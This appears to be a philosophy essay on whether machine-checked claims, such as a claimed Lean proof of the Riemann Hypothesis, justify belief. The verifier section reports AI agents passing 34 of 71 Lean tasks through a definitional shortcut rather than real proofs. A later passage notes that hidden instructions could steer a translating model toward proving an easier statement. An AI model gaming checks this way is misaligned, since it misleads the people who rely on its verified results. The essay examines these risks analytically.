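# Epistemic justification for claims checked by machines

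## Believing a claim because a machine checked it

People increasingly accept theorems, programs and research findings because an automated system has checked them, often without being able to follow the check themselves. Philosophers use the term *epistemic justification* for whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold as true, rather than a lucky guess. Whether a machine's check can justify a belief in this sense, and whether that belief then counts as knowledge, became a pressing question for mathematicians in November 2026.

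On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. He had worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. He did not publish a proof in prose. A machine-generated draft had run past 250,000 pages and he thought it unreadable, the Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. A day after the announcement, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, declared "full confidence" in the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

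Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the whole argument. A number theorist whose theorem assumes the Riemann Hypothesis, as thousands of published results do, might still read the joint statement and remove the assumption without looking at the code. By contrast, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, requires publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years before it considers a prize, as the International Business Times reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Is the number theorist being hasty, or does she already have enough justification?

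### What a proof assistant checks

Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program that checks mathematical proofs and rejects any proof with a step that does not follow from the rules. A very small theorem is enough to show how this works: the sum of two even numbers is even. On paper, if m = 2a and n = 2b, then m + n = 2(a + b), which is again twice a whole number. In Lean the same argument can look like this:

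```
theorem sum_even (m n : Nat) (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first two lines state the theorem that if m = 2a for some a and n = 2b for some b, then m + n = 2c for some c. The other lines are *tactics*, instructions for building a proof. They extract a and b from the assumptions, supply a + b as the required c, and call `omega`, a procedure that searches for derivations in simple arithmetic, to prove m + n = 2(a + b).

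Lean turns the tactics into a single *proof term* that contains the whole derivation. The *kernel*, a small part of Lean that accepts or rejects proofs, then checks this term. The tactics never reach the kernel, as *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains, so a bug in `omega` cannot by itself get a false theorem accepted. If the author had offered a · b instead of a + b, no derivation of the equation would exist, and the kernel would reject any term offered as one.

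*A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026), which describes a formal proof of almost two million lines prepared with AI assistance, states that the kernel applies the same rules whether a person or an AI agent wrote the term. Claude's part in the Riemann proof is therefore no reason to distrust the kernel's check of it.

The kernel does not test whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose the author of the little theorem had left out the 2 everywhere and written `m = a`, `n = b` and `m + n = c`. Every number meets those conditions, so the kernel would correctly accept the theorem, but the theorem would not be about even numbers.

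### Claim, artefact, verdict and reader

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, November 2026) gives a scheme for any field that separates the claim, the artefact and the verdict. The *claim* is what an author asserts, in words or formulas. The *artefact* is what a machine checks or runs, such as a formal theorem, a statistical script or a simulation model. The *verdict* is what the tool reports about the artefact, such as "proof accepted", "p < 0.05" or "converged". To discuss belief, we must also include the reader, who sees the verdict and comes to believe the claim.

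The formal theorem may not state what the author asserted, which leaves a gap between claim and artefact. The tool may also report wrongly on what it was given, which leaves a gap between artefact and verdict. A validated tool addresses the second gap, but Eigner and colleagues argue that no tool addresses the first. A correct verdict can therefore concern something other than the claim.

The verdict on a machine-checked sentence can depend on how one number in it is read. In one run, an AI agent with three mathematical tools received the sentence "The largest value of f(x) = xe⁻ˣ on [0, ∞) is 0.37". The largest value is 1/e, about 0.3679. When 0.37 was read as exactly 37/100, the proof checker Lean accepted a proof that the sentence is false. When 0.37 was read as a rounded figure, meaning that the maximum lies between 0.365 and 0.375, Lean accepted a proof that the sentence is true. Only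 the person who wrote the sentence can decide which verdict applies to the claim.

In the Riemann case, the claim is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The artefact is Alpöge's library with its final theorem. A public log by Andrew Sutherland of MIT, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), documents the step from artefact to verdict. On the day of the announcement, Sutherland recorded that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also recorded that nanoda, a kernel written independently in Rust, had accepted the entire proof in under 28 minutes. Lean's own kernel had replayed every module, but its separate run over the exported proof had not finished.

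The step from claim to artefact took a different kind of work. Alpöge's theorem uses a definition of the Riemann Hypothesis that was already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported on a formal statement of the hypothesis for that library more than a year earlier. Volunteers wrote a file that contains this statement and imports only Mathlib, and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities add that experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it. The programs thus reduced what people had to read from a library of 17 million lines to a two-line formula and the definitions it depends on.

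Maier lists two assumptions, that the kernels are correct and that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean. The second is easy to forget. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. That is roughly right for the step from artefact to verdict. But if Mathlib's definition were faulty, the number theorist would have no support for what she believes, even if every program were free of bugs.

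### Justification and opacity

Traditional epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, takes knowledge to be justified true belief. In *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*, Kubyshkina and Petrolo start from this analysis and note a well-known problem with it. Edmund Gettier described justified beliefs that are true only by luck, and few people would call those knowledge. We can set luck aside for now. The number theorist believes the hypothesis, so if it is true, only the justification is in doubt.

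Philosophers disagree about what a person needs for her belief to be justified. *Internalism* requires that she have access to the reasons that support her belief. *Externalism* requires only a suitable connection between the belief and the truth, even if she could say nothing about that connection. In reliabilism, the best-known externalist view, the connection is a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, describe the contrast as a question of whether the believer must have cognitive access to what makes her true belief knowledge.

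An externalist can call the number theorist justified even if she has never heard of a kernel, as long as the route from Alpöge's files to her belief leads to the truth. An internalist will ask what reasons she could cite. She can't cite the steps of the proof, which are out of her reach, but she could cite the joint statement, Sutherland's log and whatever she knows about how kernels work. These are reasons to think that the check was sound, but they don't explain why the hypothesis is true. If the internalist accepts them, he concedes that a person can know a theorem without understanding why it holds, which many mathematicians will find a strange kind of knowledge. Rejecting them is also a problem, because mathematicians have always relied on published results whose proofs they never read.

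Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* also distinguishes internal from external justification, but there the terms mean internal or external to the algorithm. One can support an output internally, by showing the functions and values that produced it, or externally, by pointing to something outside the algorithm, such as a record of accurate outputs. An internalist about belief can still use a track record as a reason, provided that the reader knows about it.

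Justification depends so heavily on outside support because the check is opaque. The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the usual definition in 2009, and Durán, Schmidt and Blatt, and Kubyshkina and Petrolo all quote it. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", meaning everything in it that matters to whether the result is right. A single unknown element therefore makes a process opaque, and the same process can be opaque to a user and transparent to its designer. Humphreys contrasted computer simulations with mathematical proofs, which mathematicians can and often do survey, but nobody has surveyed the Riemann proof.

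The proof is opaque because it is long. Each step applies a stated rule, and a trained person could check any one of them. At ten seconds a line and eight hours every day, checking all 17 million lines would take about sixteen years. Humphreys's 2004 remarks on opacity in computational science, which Durán reproduces, fit a long formal proof very well. He attributed the opacity to the need for speed, and said that a computation would become transparent if one could slow it down until a human could examine each step.

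Someone who doubts a formal proof can pick a line and examine it, but the output of a neural network comes with no comparable line to examine. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers adjusted during training. Someone could print out all the numbers and redo each multiplication by hand and still not know why the answer should be right, because no rule of inference connects the multiplications to the truth of the output. Kubyshkina and Petrolo give the example of a face-recognition network whose user may not know which images it was trained on or what its hidden layers compute. When such a system fails, the computer scientist Judea Pearl wrote, "you don't have a clue about what went wrong".

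### Four kinds of verifier

A *verifier* is any automated system that gives verdicts, and most verifiers are much weaker than Lean's kernel. How much a reader may conclude from a pass depends on the kind of verifier that gave it.

A **proof checker** gives the strongest verdict. According to *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a pass establishes the formal statement relative to the kernel, the definitions, the imported results and the axioms. It does not settle what the statement means. Users can also miss gaps in the proof. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor shows a blue double tick beside an accepted theorem even if the theorem depends on an earlier result whose proof is unfinished. To find out, the user needs to run another command that lists the axioms in use.

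*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in one group of cooperating AI agents, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition rather than a real proof. Catching this can take little reading. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) found that, for one laboratory's published proofs, a person would need to read only 0.263 per cent of the Lean code to judge the statements. According to the laboratory's own records, no human expert in the field had done so.

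A **test suite** runs a program on a list of inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. For the theorem about even numbers, a suite might try all 251,001 ordered pairs of even numbers from 0 to 1,000. Passing would establish the result only for those pairs, whereas the five lines of Lean cover every pair. Passing also doesn't show that the expected outputs capture what the program is for. Eigner and colleagues report that when researchers made the tests of a standard coding benchmark more thorough, a substantial share of the solutions that had counted as correct failed.

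With a **statistical or simulation script**, a pass shows that this calculation, with these data and this model, gave this result. The paper may describe a different test, sample or data-exclusion rule from the one in the script. Eigner and colleagues' statistical toolchain runs each analysis in both Python and R and compares the numbers, and they note that agreement shows the computation is right for that plan, which may be the wrong plan. Even a correctly calculated test with a threshold of 0.05 will give a significant result about one time in twenty when there is no effect. For a simulation, "converged" means that the program has solved its simplified, discretised equations. Only measurement can show whether those equations describe the physical system.

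The fourth kind is the **learned judge**, a trained model, usually a language model, that assesses an output. A pass establishes only that this model, given these instructions, approved. The approval rests on no axioms and often on no written specification, so its worth depends on how often the judge has been right about similar cases. Unlike a kernel, though, a learned judge can compare the claim in ordinary words with the artefact. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that during the making of a 2025 benchmark, automated semantic filtering rejected most of the translations into Lean that Lean itself had accepted, and human experts then found further errors in what was left. But in a 2026 project that put 26 textbooks into Lean, other AI systems did most of the checking for meaning, and Eigner and colleagues cite a finding that many of the resulting statements were wrong. They also warn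 that an AI auditor that shares its training with the system that produced the work may share its blind spots.

The verifier with the best-founded verdicts cannot assess whether the artefact matches the claim, and the verifier that can examine that match is opaque. How can a check that nobody follows justify a belief, and how far should a pass raise a reader's confidence? What would show that the artefact matches the claim? Who checks the checker? Can a belief that passed every check still be true only by luck? Where doubt remains, how much of it can one remove by keeping records, replicating the result and seriously trying to refute it?

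## How an opaque check can justify belief

Long before Lean existed, mathematicians had to decide whether to believe a proof that nobody could read in full. In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that he could colour a map of England's counties with four colours so that no neighbouring counties matched. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to complete the first proof that four colours are enough for every map. They later wrote that the result dismayed some mathematicians because the proof made unprecedented use of computers and was longer than the profession had traditionally accepted.

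They supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. Working largely by hand, they showed that it would have to contain at least one of 1,482 particular arrangements of countries. A computer then checked that none of these can occur in a smallest counterexample. Roughly, one could always shrink the map there, colour the smaller map with four colours and turn the result into a four-colouring of the original. So no map needs five colours. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, are not entirely convinced that 1,482 cases exceed human patience, since the phone game Candy Crush Saga has 17,495 levels. But a single case can be enormous. Some arrangements sit inside a ring of 14 countries, and the ring alone has 199,291 colourings, even if those that differ only in the names of the colours are counted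 as one.

Mathematicians have largely accepted the theorem anyway. Suppose a graph theorist cites it without having read the program or its output. What, if anything, justifies her belief in it?

### A proof or an experiment?

On the view that *Revisiting “The New 4CT Problem”* (2024) labels traditional, a mathematical proof is surveyable, gives certainty and convinces anyone who understands it. It also gives *a priori* knowledge, meaning knowledge whose support does not come from observation or experiment. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the four-colour proof does not fit this picture. His argument, as Tanswell and Berg present it, has these steps:

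1. A proof gives a priori knowledge only if a person can survey it, that is, understand and verify it as a whole.
2. No mathematician has surveyed the four-colour proof, and probably none ever will.
3. A computer run fills the gap, and only experience tells us that computer runs give correct results.
4. Belief in the theorem therefore rests partly on an experiment, and whoever knows the theorem knows it *a posteriori*, with help from experience.

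Someone could accept every step of Tymoczko's argument and still have no doubt that the four-colour theorem is true. He was asking what kind of support the theorem has, and experimental support can be very strong.

In *Computer Proof* (1980), Paul Teller rejected the requirement that a proof be surveyable. He held that an argument is a proof if its steps establish the conclusion, and that people need to survey it only to find out whether they do. On his view, using a computer gives mathematicians a new way to check proofs but does not change the concept of proof.

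The contrast between proofs and experiments, which Secco and Pereira (2017) trace through the later debate, is also less sharp than Tymoczko's argument requires. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out in 1980 that traditional proofs contain calculations too. For example, a proof might use the product of two twenty-digit numbers. A reader who accepts the product without redoing the multiplication has empirical grounds for believing that the author did it correctly. Her grounds are also empirical if the author used a machine, and they are probably better.

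This reply forces Tymoczko either to count most long proofs as partly experimental or to stop treating the four-colour proof as special. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra, has a proof that runs to thousands of pages by many authors. Tanswell and Berg note that even the mathematicians involved expect the proof to contain many errors, though they believe experts could easily fix them. If a theorem needs a surveyable proof, the classification fails that requirement, just as the four-colour theorem does.

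Tymoczko has a point that computers introduce a source of error that hand-written proofs don't have. In the 1990s the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that his programs for generating prime numbers were giving wrong results, and traced the fault to the division circuit of Intel's Pentium processor. He could not have found it by reading his own code. Hand-written proofs can still contain mistakes of other kinds, such as those an author makes when tired.

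### Relying on a computer as one relies on a person

By the last line of even a one-page proof, the reader depends on her memory of the first, and memory sometimes fails. If that dependence made her justification empirical, hardly any knowledge would be a priori. The philosopher Tyler Burge held that it does not, because memory in a deduction is "purely preservative". Malmgren explains in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* that Burge meant memory keeps an earlier result available for use and adds nothing to the justification for it. Burge said the same of sight and hearing when people use them to take in what others tell them.

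Burge's account depends on distinguishing two ways of having a right to a belief. A person has a *justification* if she has a reason for the belief. She has an *entitlement* if she may rely on a source without having a reason to think it reliable, as a child may rely on her eyesight. Burge argued that people have a default entitlement to accept what someone presents to them as true, if they understand it and have no stronger reason for doubt. *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) separates this into an entitlement to rely on one's own understanding and an entitlement to rely on the rationality of the source. Both entitlements are a priori, but experience can overturn them.

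In 1998 Burge extended his account of testimony to computer proofs (see *Tyler Burge*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The computer need not have a mind, since people with minds designed it to produce intelligible output that presents a theorem as true. The graph theorist may therefore accept the four-colour theorem without first studying the machine's track record, and her knowledge of it can be a priori. If she then hears that the machine had a faulty division circuit, she loses her entitlement to accept the theorem until somebody has dealt with the fault.

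In *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, David Christensen and Hilary Kornblith describe Burge's view as a dramatic extension of the older view that people have a basic right to believe what others tell them. A critic will say that the graph theorist had to see the word "four" on the page, so her belief depends on her eyesight as much as a belief about the weather does. Burge answers that her eyes gave her access to the theorem but no evidence for it. That seems right if she goes on to check the proof herself. It is harder to accept if she has only a report that a proof exists, because the report is then her evidence.

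Language models make more trouble for Burge's account, which relies on intelligible statements usually coming from a source that aims at truth. A language model writes intelligible mathematics whether or not the mathematics is right. Its users know this, so they have no default entitlement to believe its proofs. A reader has better grounds for believing a kernel's "accepted", because its designers wrote it to print that word only when every step follows. But if she relies on how people built the kernel, she is giving reasons for her belief, so in Burge's terms she has a justification rather than an entitlement.

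### Track records and their limits

Reliabilists do not ask whether her knowledge is a priori, only whether her belief came about in a reliable way. Alvin Goldman set out this view in 1979 as *process reliabilism*, and Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extended it to computers in 2018 under the name *computational reliabilism*. In their formulation, which Schmidt and Blatt quote, a person's belief in a proposition is justified if it results from a reliable computational process. Nobody has to see inside the process. They do, however, want people to be able to give reasons for calling it reliable, and they name four places to look:

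- *Verification and validation*: tests of whether the program computes what its designers intended, and whether the results fit what people know independently.
- *Robustness analysis*: whether the result survives changes in the assumptions and settings.
- *A history of successful and unsuccessful use*.
- *Expert knowledge*: the judgement of people who know the method and its subject.

A reliabilist can, with few reservations, call the graph theorist justified in believing the four-colour theorem. Lipton (2009), in *the four color theorem*, recalls that mathematicians found and repaired mistakes in the details of the original proof. A later team produced a new proof that avoids some of the trickiest arguments and needs 633 arrangements instead of 1,482, so two different lists and programs have led to the same conclusion. Georges Gonthier then wrote a formal proof and had a proof assistant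 check it.

Durán has since sorted the indicators into three types. The first covers technical performance, such as accuracy and low error rates. The second covers how scientists build their concepts and theories into the program. The third is social, and includes debate, replication and whether scientific communities accept or reject results.

Any reliabilist must say which cases the success rate should cover, which is a well-known difficulty. Suppose a checker has given 10,000 verdicts and ten were wrong, so it is right 99.9 per cent of the time. If all ten errors fell among the twenty longest proofs, it is right only half the time on very long proofs. The number theorist must then decide which figure to use for a proof of 17 million lines. Stefan Buijsman, whom Durán cites, argues that a reliabilist must provide a method for fixing the range of cases. Without one, anybody can make a process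 look reliable or unreliable by choosing the range.

Humphreys, who defined epistemic opacity, raised a related worry about rare but grave errors. The Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds into its first flight. Its guidance software had tried to convert a 64-bit number for horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, but the number exceeded 32,767, the largest value such an integer can hold. Engineers had reused that software from Ariane 4, where it had always worked. Humphreys held that one such error is enough reason to stop judging a program reliable, however good its average performance.

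Durán thinks this is too strict and that the right response to an error depends on its cause. He suggests running the program again under similar conditions. If the same grave error comes back, it is probably systematic; otherwise, the user may have been unlucky. If an indicator was good only for certain conditions, users should suspend judgement until those conditions return or somebody adapts the program. If it was the wrong indicator, they should replace it. Two researchers claimed that a neural network could recognise criminals from their faces with about 95 per cent accuracy. Durán thinks this high score was the wrong reason to believe the network's outputs, because it came almost entirely from matching facial traits between databases, and nothing in the program represented what crime is or what causes it.

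In other cases, nobody thought of the indicator that was needed. An American system for scoring the risk of opioid misuse flagged a patient as a drug shopper because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Durán's remedy is wider scientific and social scrutiny, which he would sometimes let override the technical indicators. This is sensible, but it gives up much of reliabilism's original attraction, which was that the believer needn't investigate anything.

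The same question arises whenever a checker meets a new sort of case. A face-recognition program may be excellent until people start wearing surgical masks. The Riemann proof is more than eight times as long as the formal proof of Hamilton's theorem, but that mostly doesn't make it a new sort of case for Lean's kernel. The kernel applies the same rules to line ten million as to line ten, and one can explain why those rules preserve truth. Users of a face-recognition network have little besides a success rate, so they can't tell how far that rate extends. Size can still cause problems for a kernel, though. The Ariane software also followed a fixed rule, and it failed when a number became too large for the space allotted to it.

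Schmidt and Blatt object to computational reliabilism on the grounds that beliefs form in people, so the process that needs to be reliable includes the person who reads the result as well as the computer. They describe a rescue robot that draws police officers a map showing only the radiation from solid objects. An officer who knows this limit will form mostly true beliefs from the map, while one who doesn't may walk into a contaminated laboratory. Likewise, Lean's blue double tick is part of a reliable process if the reader knows to check the axioms as well, but not if she takes the tick as final.

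Schmidt and Blatt think that how reliable a check must be depends on what is at stake. Someone may remember that her bank opens on Saturdays and put off a deposit until then. Most people will say she knows the bank will be open if a mistake would cost her a small fine, but that she should have checked if a mistake would ruin her. Some philosophers disagree and hold that stakes affect only how one should act. Both sides can agree that the graph theorist needs less assurance to mention the theorem in a lecture than an engineer needs to build a safety system on a verified program.

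Most readers cannot judge any of these indicators. Schmidt and Blatt therefore want institutions to certify computational systems. Developers would give the certifier a "construction model", which lists the main design choices, the components and the problems they foresee. The joint statement on the Riemann proof partly served as a certification, but its signatories maintain the software whose result they vouched for. Sutherland's log is separate evidence because he was checking other people's work, and his tools included other people's kernel.

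### A proof that nobody reads

In 1979, the year of Tymoczko's paper, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. Tymoczko (1986) reprinted both papers in an anthology. De Millo and his colleagues attacked program verification, the effort to prove formally that software meets its specification. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, criticise it, simplify it and use it in their own work. They thought nobody would do this for the long, dull proofs that verification produces, so those proofs could not earn the same confidence.

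*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) applies the thesis to AI. It responds to OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 machine-written manuscripts, which claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Lean had checked 162 of the manuscripts. In DeMillo and Lipton's view, an unreadable machine proof "fails to function as a proof at all", and the verdict on it carries a single bit of information, verified or not verified.

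Part of the dispute is over the word "proof". Auslander (2008) borrows Reuben Hersh's idea of a "practical proof", an argument that convinces a qualified sceptical expert, and contrasts it with a formal proof, which supplies every logical step without appealing to intuition. An unread formal proof is not a practical proof, but that doesn't mean nobody may believe the theorem. The 1979 thesis contains two claims that need different replies. The first, about truth, is that people are not justified in believing a theorem until a community has read and absorbed its proof. The second, about understanding, is that an unread proof gives mathematicians nothing they can use.

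Reading by experts gives reason to believe a theorem because experts catch mistakes. If that is why reading is valuable, a check that catches more mistakes should give more reason to believe the theorem. A proof assistant's kernel checks every line of a proof, whereas Tanswell and Berg cite several studies in which referees of mathematical papers often did not check correctness.

DeMillo and Lipton could answer that readers also catch bad definitions, and their best example is Euler's formula. Euler claimed that V − E + F = 2 for any solid with V corners, E edges and F flat faces. This holds for a cube, where 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid cube with a smaller cubical hole sealed inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Mathematicians argued for about a century before they could define the solids for which the formula is true. A kernel would not have helped, because it checks a proof against whatever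 definitions it is given. But people can argue about definitions without reading the proof, as the volunteers did when they isolated the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis.

The two also object that checkers have bugs. This objection raises the question of who checks the checker, and it does not depend on anything social. They further predict that formal provers "will always report FAILED" on truly interesting theorems, but Gonthier had formally proved the four-colour theorem years before they wrote this.

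Lipton wrote that he tended to believe Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem, though he had no first-hand knowledge of it. He knew Appel's son, who had helped with the programming, and he liked Haken's modesty about how much of the credit the two deserved. "Someone like that deserves to be right," he added. Lipton was relying on testimony from people he trusted, which is a social process but involves no reading of the proof. The number theorist who relies on the Riemann announcement is in much the same position, though with better documentation.

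In discussing usefulness, DeMillo and Lipton grant that the definitions are perfect, the checker has no flaws and the proof has no errors, and then ask "So what?" They object that a reader would know that the theorem holds without understanding why. She could not explain which assumptions are essential, adapt the method to another problem or teach it to a student. This objection gives no reason to doubt the theorem, which must be true given what they grant.

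Mathematicians have long accepted that knowing a theorem is true differs from understanding why it is true. After the new proof of the four-colour theorem had appeared, Thomas wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the theorem was "not yet fully understood", but he did not mean that it might be false. DeMillo and Lipton themselves mention that Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg found an elementary proof of the prime number theorem half a century after others had proved it. Mathematicians already knew the result, and honoured the new proof for what else it taught them.

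A proof short enough to read can still be hard to understand. Aaronson, in *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*, compares two computer proofs. The 2016 solution of the Pythagorean triples problem, which is about colouring whole numbers with two colours, takes up 200 terabytes. William McCune's 1996 solution of the Robbins conjecture in algebra takes up half a page, but its substitutions are so strange that no human had found them in 60 years. A student can check every line of McCune's proof and still wonder why it works.

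DeMillo and Lipton go too far when they put the usefulness of an unreadable proof at effectively zero. They say that no one systematically goes through mathematics deleting "if" clauses, so a theorem that assumes an open conjecture loses nothing while the conjecture stays open. But what a person may conclude from such a theorem does change. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that, if the Riemann Hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upwards

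|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / 8π,

where π(x) is the number of primes up to x and li(x) is a standard integral that anyone can compute. For x = 10⁴⁰ the right-hand side is about 3.7 × 10²⁰, while the number of primes is about 1.1 × 10³⁸. Nobody could count those primes, yet whoever knows that the hypothesis holds knows their number to better than one part in 10¹⁷. She doesn't need to understand why it holds.

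Their claim about understanding is otherwise largely right. A library of verified statements would be a poor substitute for mathematics, and 722 manuscripts can use up much of the attention that people need for understanding anything. DeMillo and Lipton propose that the makers of a theorem prover submit one result to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable abstracts, and defend it before an audience. This would be a good test of whether anybody can explain the result, but a far weaker test of whether it is true, since the Society's acceptance doesn't certify correctness, as they say.

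### Trust in someone who can answer for the result

The philosopher John Hardwig observed in 1985 that scientists working in teams cannot check most of what their colleagues do, often because they lack the training. Either no individual knows the joint result, or people can know things that they are justified in believing partly because they trust others. He later called the trustworthiness of members of a scientific community "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge". The graph theorist fits his description because she trusts Appel and Haken and the people who examined their work.

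Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that AI disrupts this arrangement. She distinguishes trust from mere reliance. A rope that snaps can disappoint you but cannot betray your trust as a friend can, because it has no responsibilities. According to a widely held view in her field, scientists may depend on work they cannot check only where they can trust someone to take responsibility for it. Instruments fit this view easily, because a chemist who does not know how her spectrometer works trusts the engineers who do.

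Some processes are opaque to everybody. Humphreys called a process *essentially* opaque to a person if, given the kind of being she is, she could never know all the elements that matter. Koskinen holds that many AI systems in science are like this even for their developers. In her example, researchers printed a small, round, colourful patch that made image classifiers report a toaster whatever else was in the picture, and it was not entirely clear why this worked. She argues that because nobody fully understands such a system, nobody can take full responsibility for it, and the chain of trust breaks. She thinks Durán and Formanek describe actual scientific practice well, but their account still leaves scientists relying on something that cannot be held responsible for its results.

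Responsibility may not require full understanding, however. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although nobody completely understands how it works, and they take responsibility for the prescription on the basis of clinical trials. The kind of certifier Schmidt and Blatt propose could take responsibility for an image classifier in a similar way. Koskinen might reply that in each new case a classifier makes choices, such as which kind of error to risk, that no trial covered and no person made. This objection is a serious difficulty for a learned judge.

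Opacity is a much less serious problem for a proof checker. People wrote Lean's kernel and nanoda, and people can read both. If a kernel accepts a false theorem, someone can find the faulty rule, and someone is responsible for fixing it. Claude's search for the Riemann proof may well be essentially opaque, but the number theorist depends only on the check that came afterwards.

### Proofs written by language models

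Tanswell and Berg argue that proofs from language models can never give "proper mathematical justification", however reliable the models become. They accept that a person without this kind of justification can still have excellent grounds for believing a theorem, such as the word of a good mathematician.

The Miller–Rabin test is a quick way to check whether a large number is prime. Each round picks a random number and performs a calculation with it. A prime always passes, and a number that is not prime passes a round with probability at most 1/4. The probability that a non-prime passes 50 independent rounds is therefore at most 4⁻⁵⁰, which is less than one in 10³⁰. Traditional proofs surely go wrong more often than that, yet mathematicians do not regard 50 passes as a proof, so they must require more of a proof than reliability.

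The argument against language models adapts a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. "Quus" is an operation that agrees with addition until the total exceeds some huge number, larger than any sum that anyone has worked out, and then gives a different answer. Every sum ever done fits quus as well as plus. A language model learns from a finite set of examples, so it could have a perfect record so far and still have learned a deviant pattern. Tanswell and Berg imagine a model for which 2 + 2 = 4 except on the 1,389th line of a proof, where it is 5.

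Human mathematicians also learn from finitely many examples. Tanswell and Berg reply that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows that such deviations are rare among them and easy to correct. Language models already fail in arbitrary ways that no person would, so deviance is a practical risk for them but little more than a theoretical possibility for people. This is a fair argument against relying on a present-day model's output alone. It is weaker against future models than Tanswell and Berg claim, because a long and varied record without strange failures would be the same sort of evidence that we have about people.

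Having a person check the model's proof helps less than one might expect. Tanswell and Berg borrow the term "reverse centaur" from the writer Cory Doctorow for an arrangement in which the machine does the creative work and a human watches for errors. People are bad at staying alert for rare mistakes, and the model's mistakes become rarer as it improves. Referees have also learned where human authors tend to make mistakes, but a model can go wrong in a routine passage that no competent mathematician would get wrong, and its fluent professional prose gives no sign of the error.

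A proof checker avoids mistakes caused by boredom, but it checks only the formal version of a proof, which may differ from the original. Tanswell and Berg consider a system in which a language model translates an informal proof into formal language and a program such as Lean checks the translation. A rejection shows little about the original proof, because the model may have introduced an error in translating it. If Lean accepts the translation, the model may still have changed the theorem into something trivial or added an assumption. An author could even hide an instruction in the text for the model to output a proof of something easier.

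Whether these objections succeed depends on who wrote the formal statement. Suppose people wrote it and the model supplied only the proof. Lean defines addition by two rules, m + 0 = m and m + (n + 1) = (m + n) + 1. If the model has learned that 2 + 2 = 5 on line 1,389, its step there will not follow from these rules, and the kernel will reject it as it would on any other line. How the model interprets the plus sign makes no difference. The final theorem in the Riemann case was checked this way, since its statement was already in Mathlib. But if the model also writes the statement and the definitions, it can use quus in place of addition, and even a faultless kernel will accept the resulting theorem about quus.

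Tanswell and Berg add that even a fully deserved acceptance would leave us with something probabilistic, as with the four-colour theorem, because we would be trusting that no error had occurred. But they concede that the mere possibility of error cannot disqualify a proof, or no proof would qualify. They mention a more promising standard from the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who requires a proof to be *transferable*, meaning that a relevant expert must become convinced just by considering its steps. If the expert has to do this in practice, the Riemann proof fails because nobody can consider its 17 million lines, and the classification of finite simple groups fails too.

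Comparing a kernel's pass to 50 rounds of Miller–Rabin also hides the fact that only Miller–Rabin has a chance of error built into its method. The test can run perfectly and still pass a number that isn't prime. If a kernel works as intended and its rules are sound, whatever it accepts follows from the axioms. The number theorist's doubts are about whether this kernel worked on this occasion and whether the statement was the right one, and a reader of a long handwritten proof has the same two doubts about its author.

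## How much a pass raises the probability of a claim

Even a sound kernel can malfunction, and most verifiers pass false claims far more often than kernels do. If a reader knows only that a claim passed, how much more confident she should become depends on three numbers: the probability *p*, before the check, that the claim is true; the rate *s* at which the verifier passes true claims; and the rate *f* at which it passes false ones (the false-accept rate).

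A pass can come from a true claim, with probability ps, or from a false one, with probability (1 − p)f. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the share of passes that come from true claims:

P(true | pass) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

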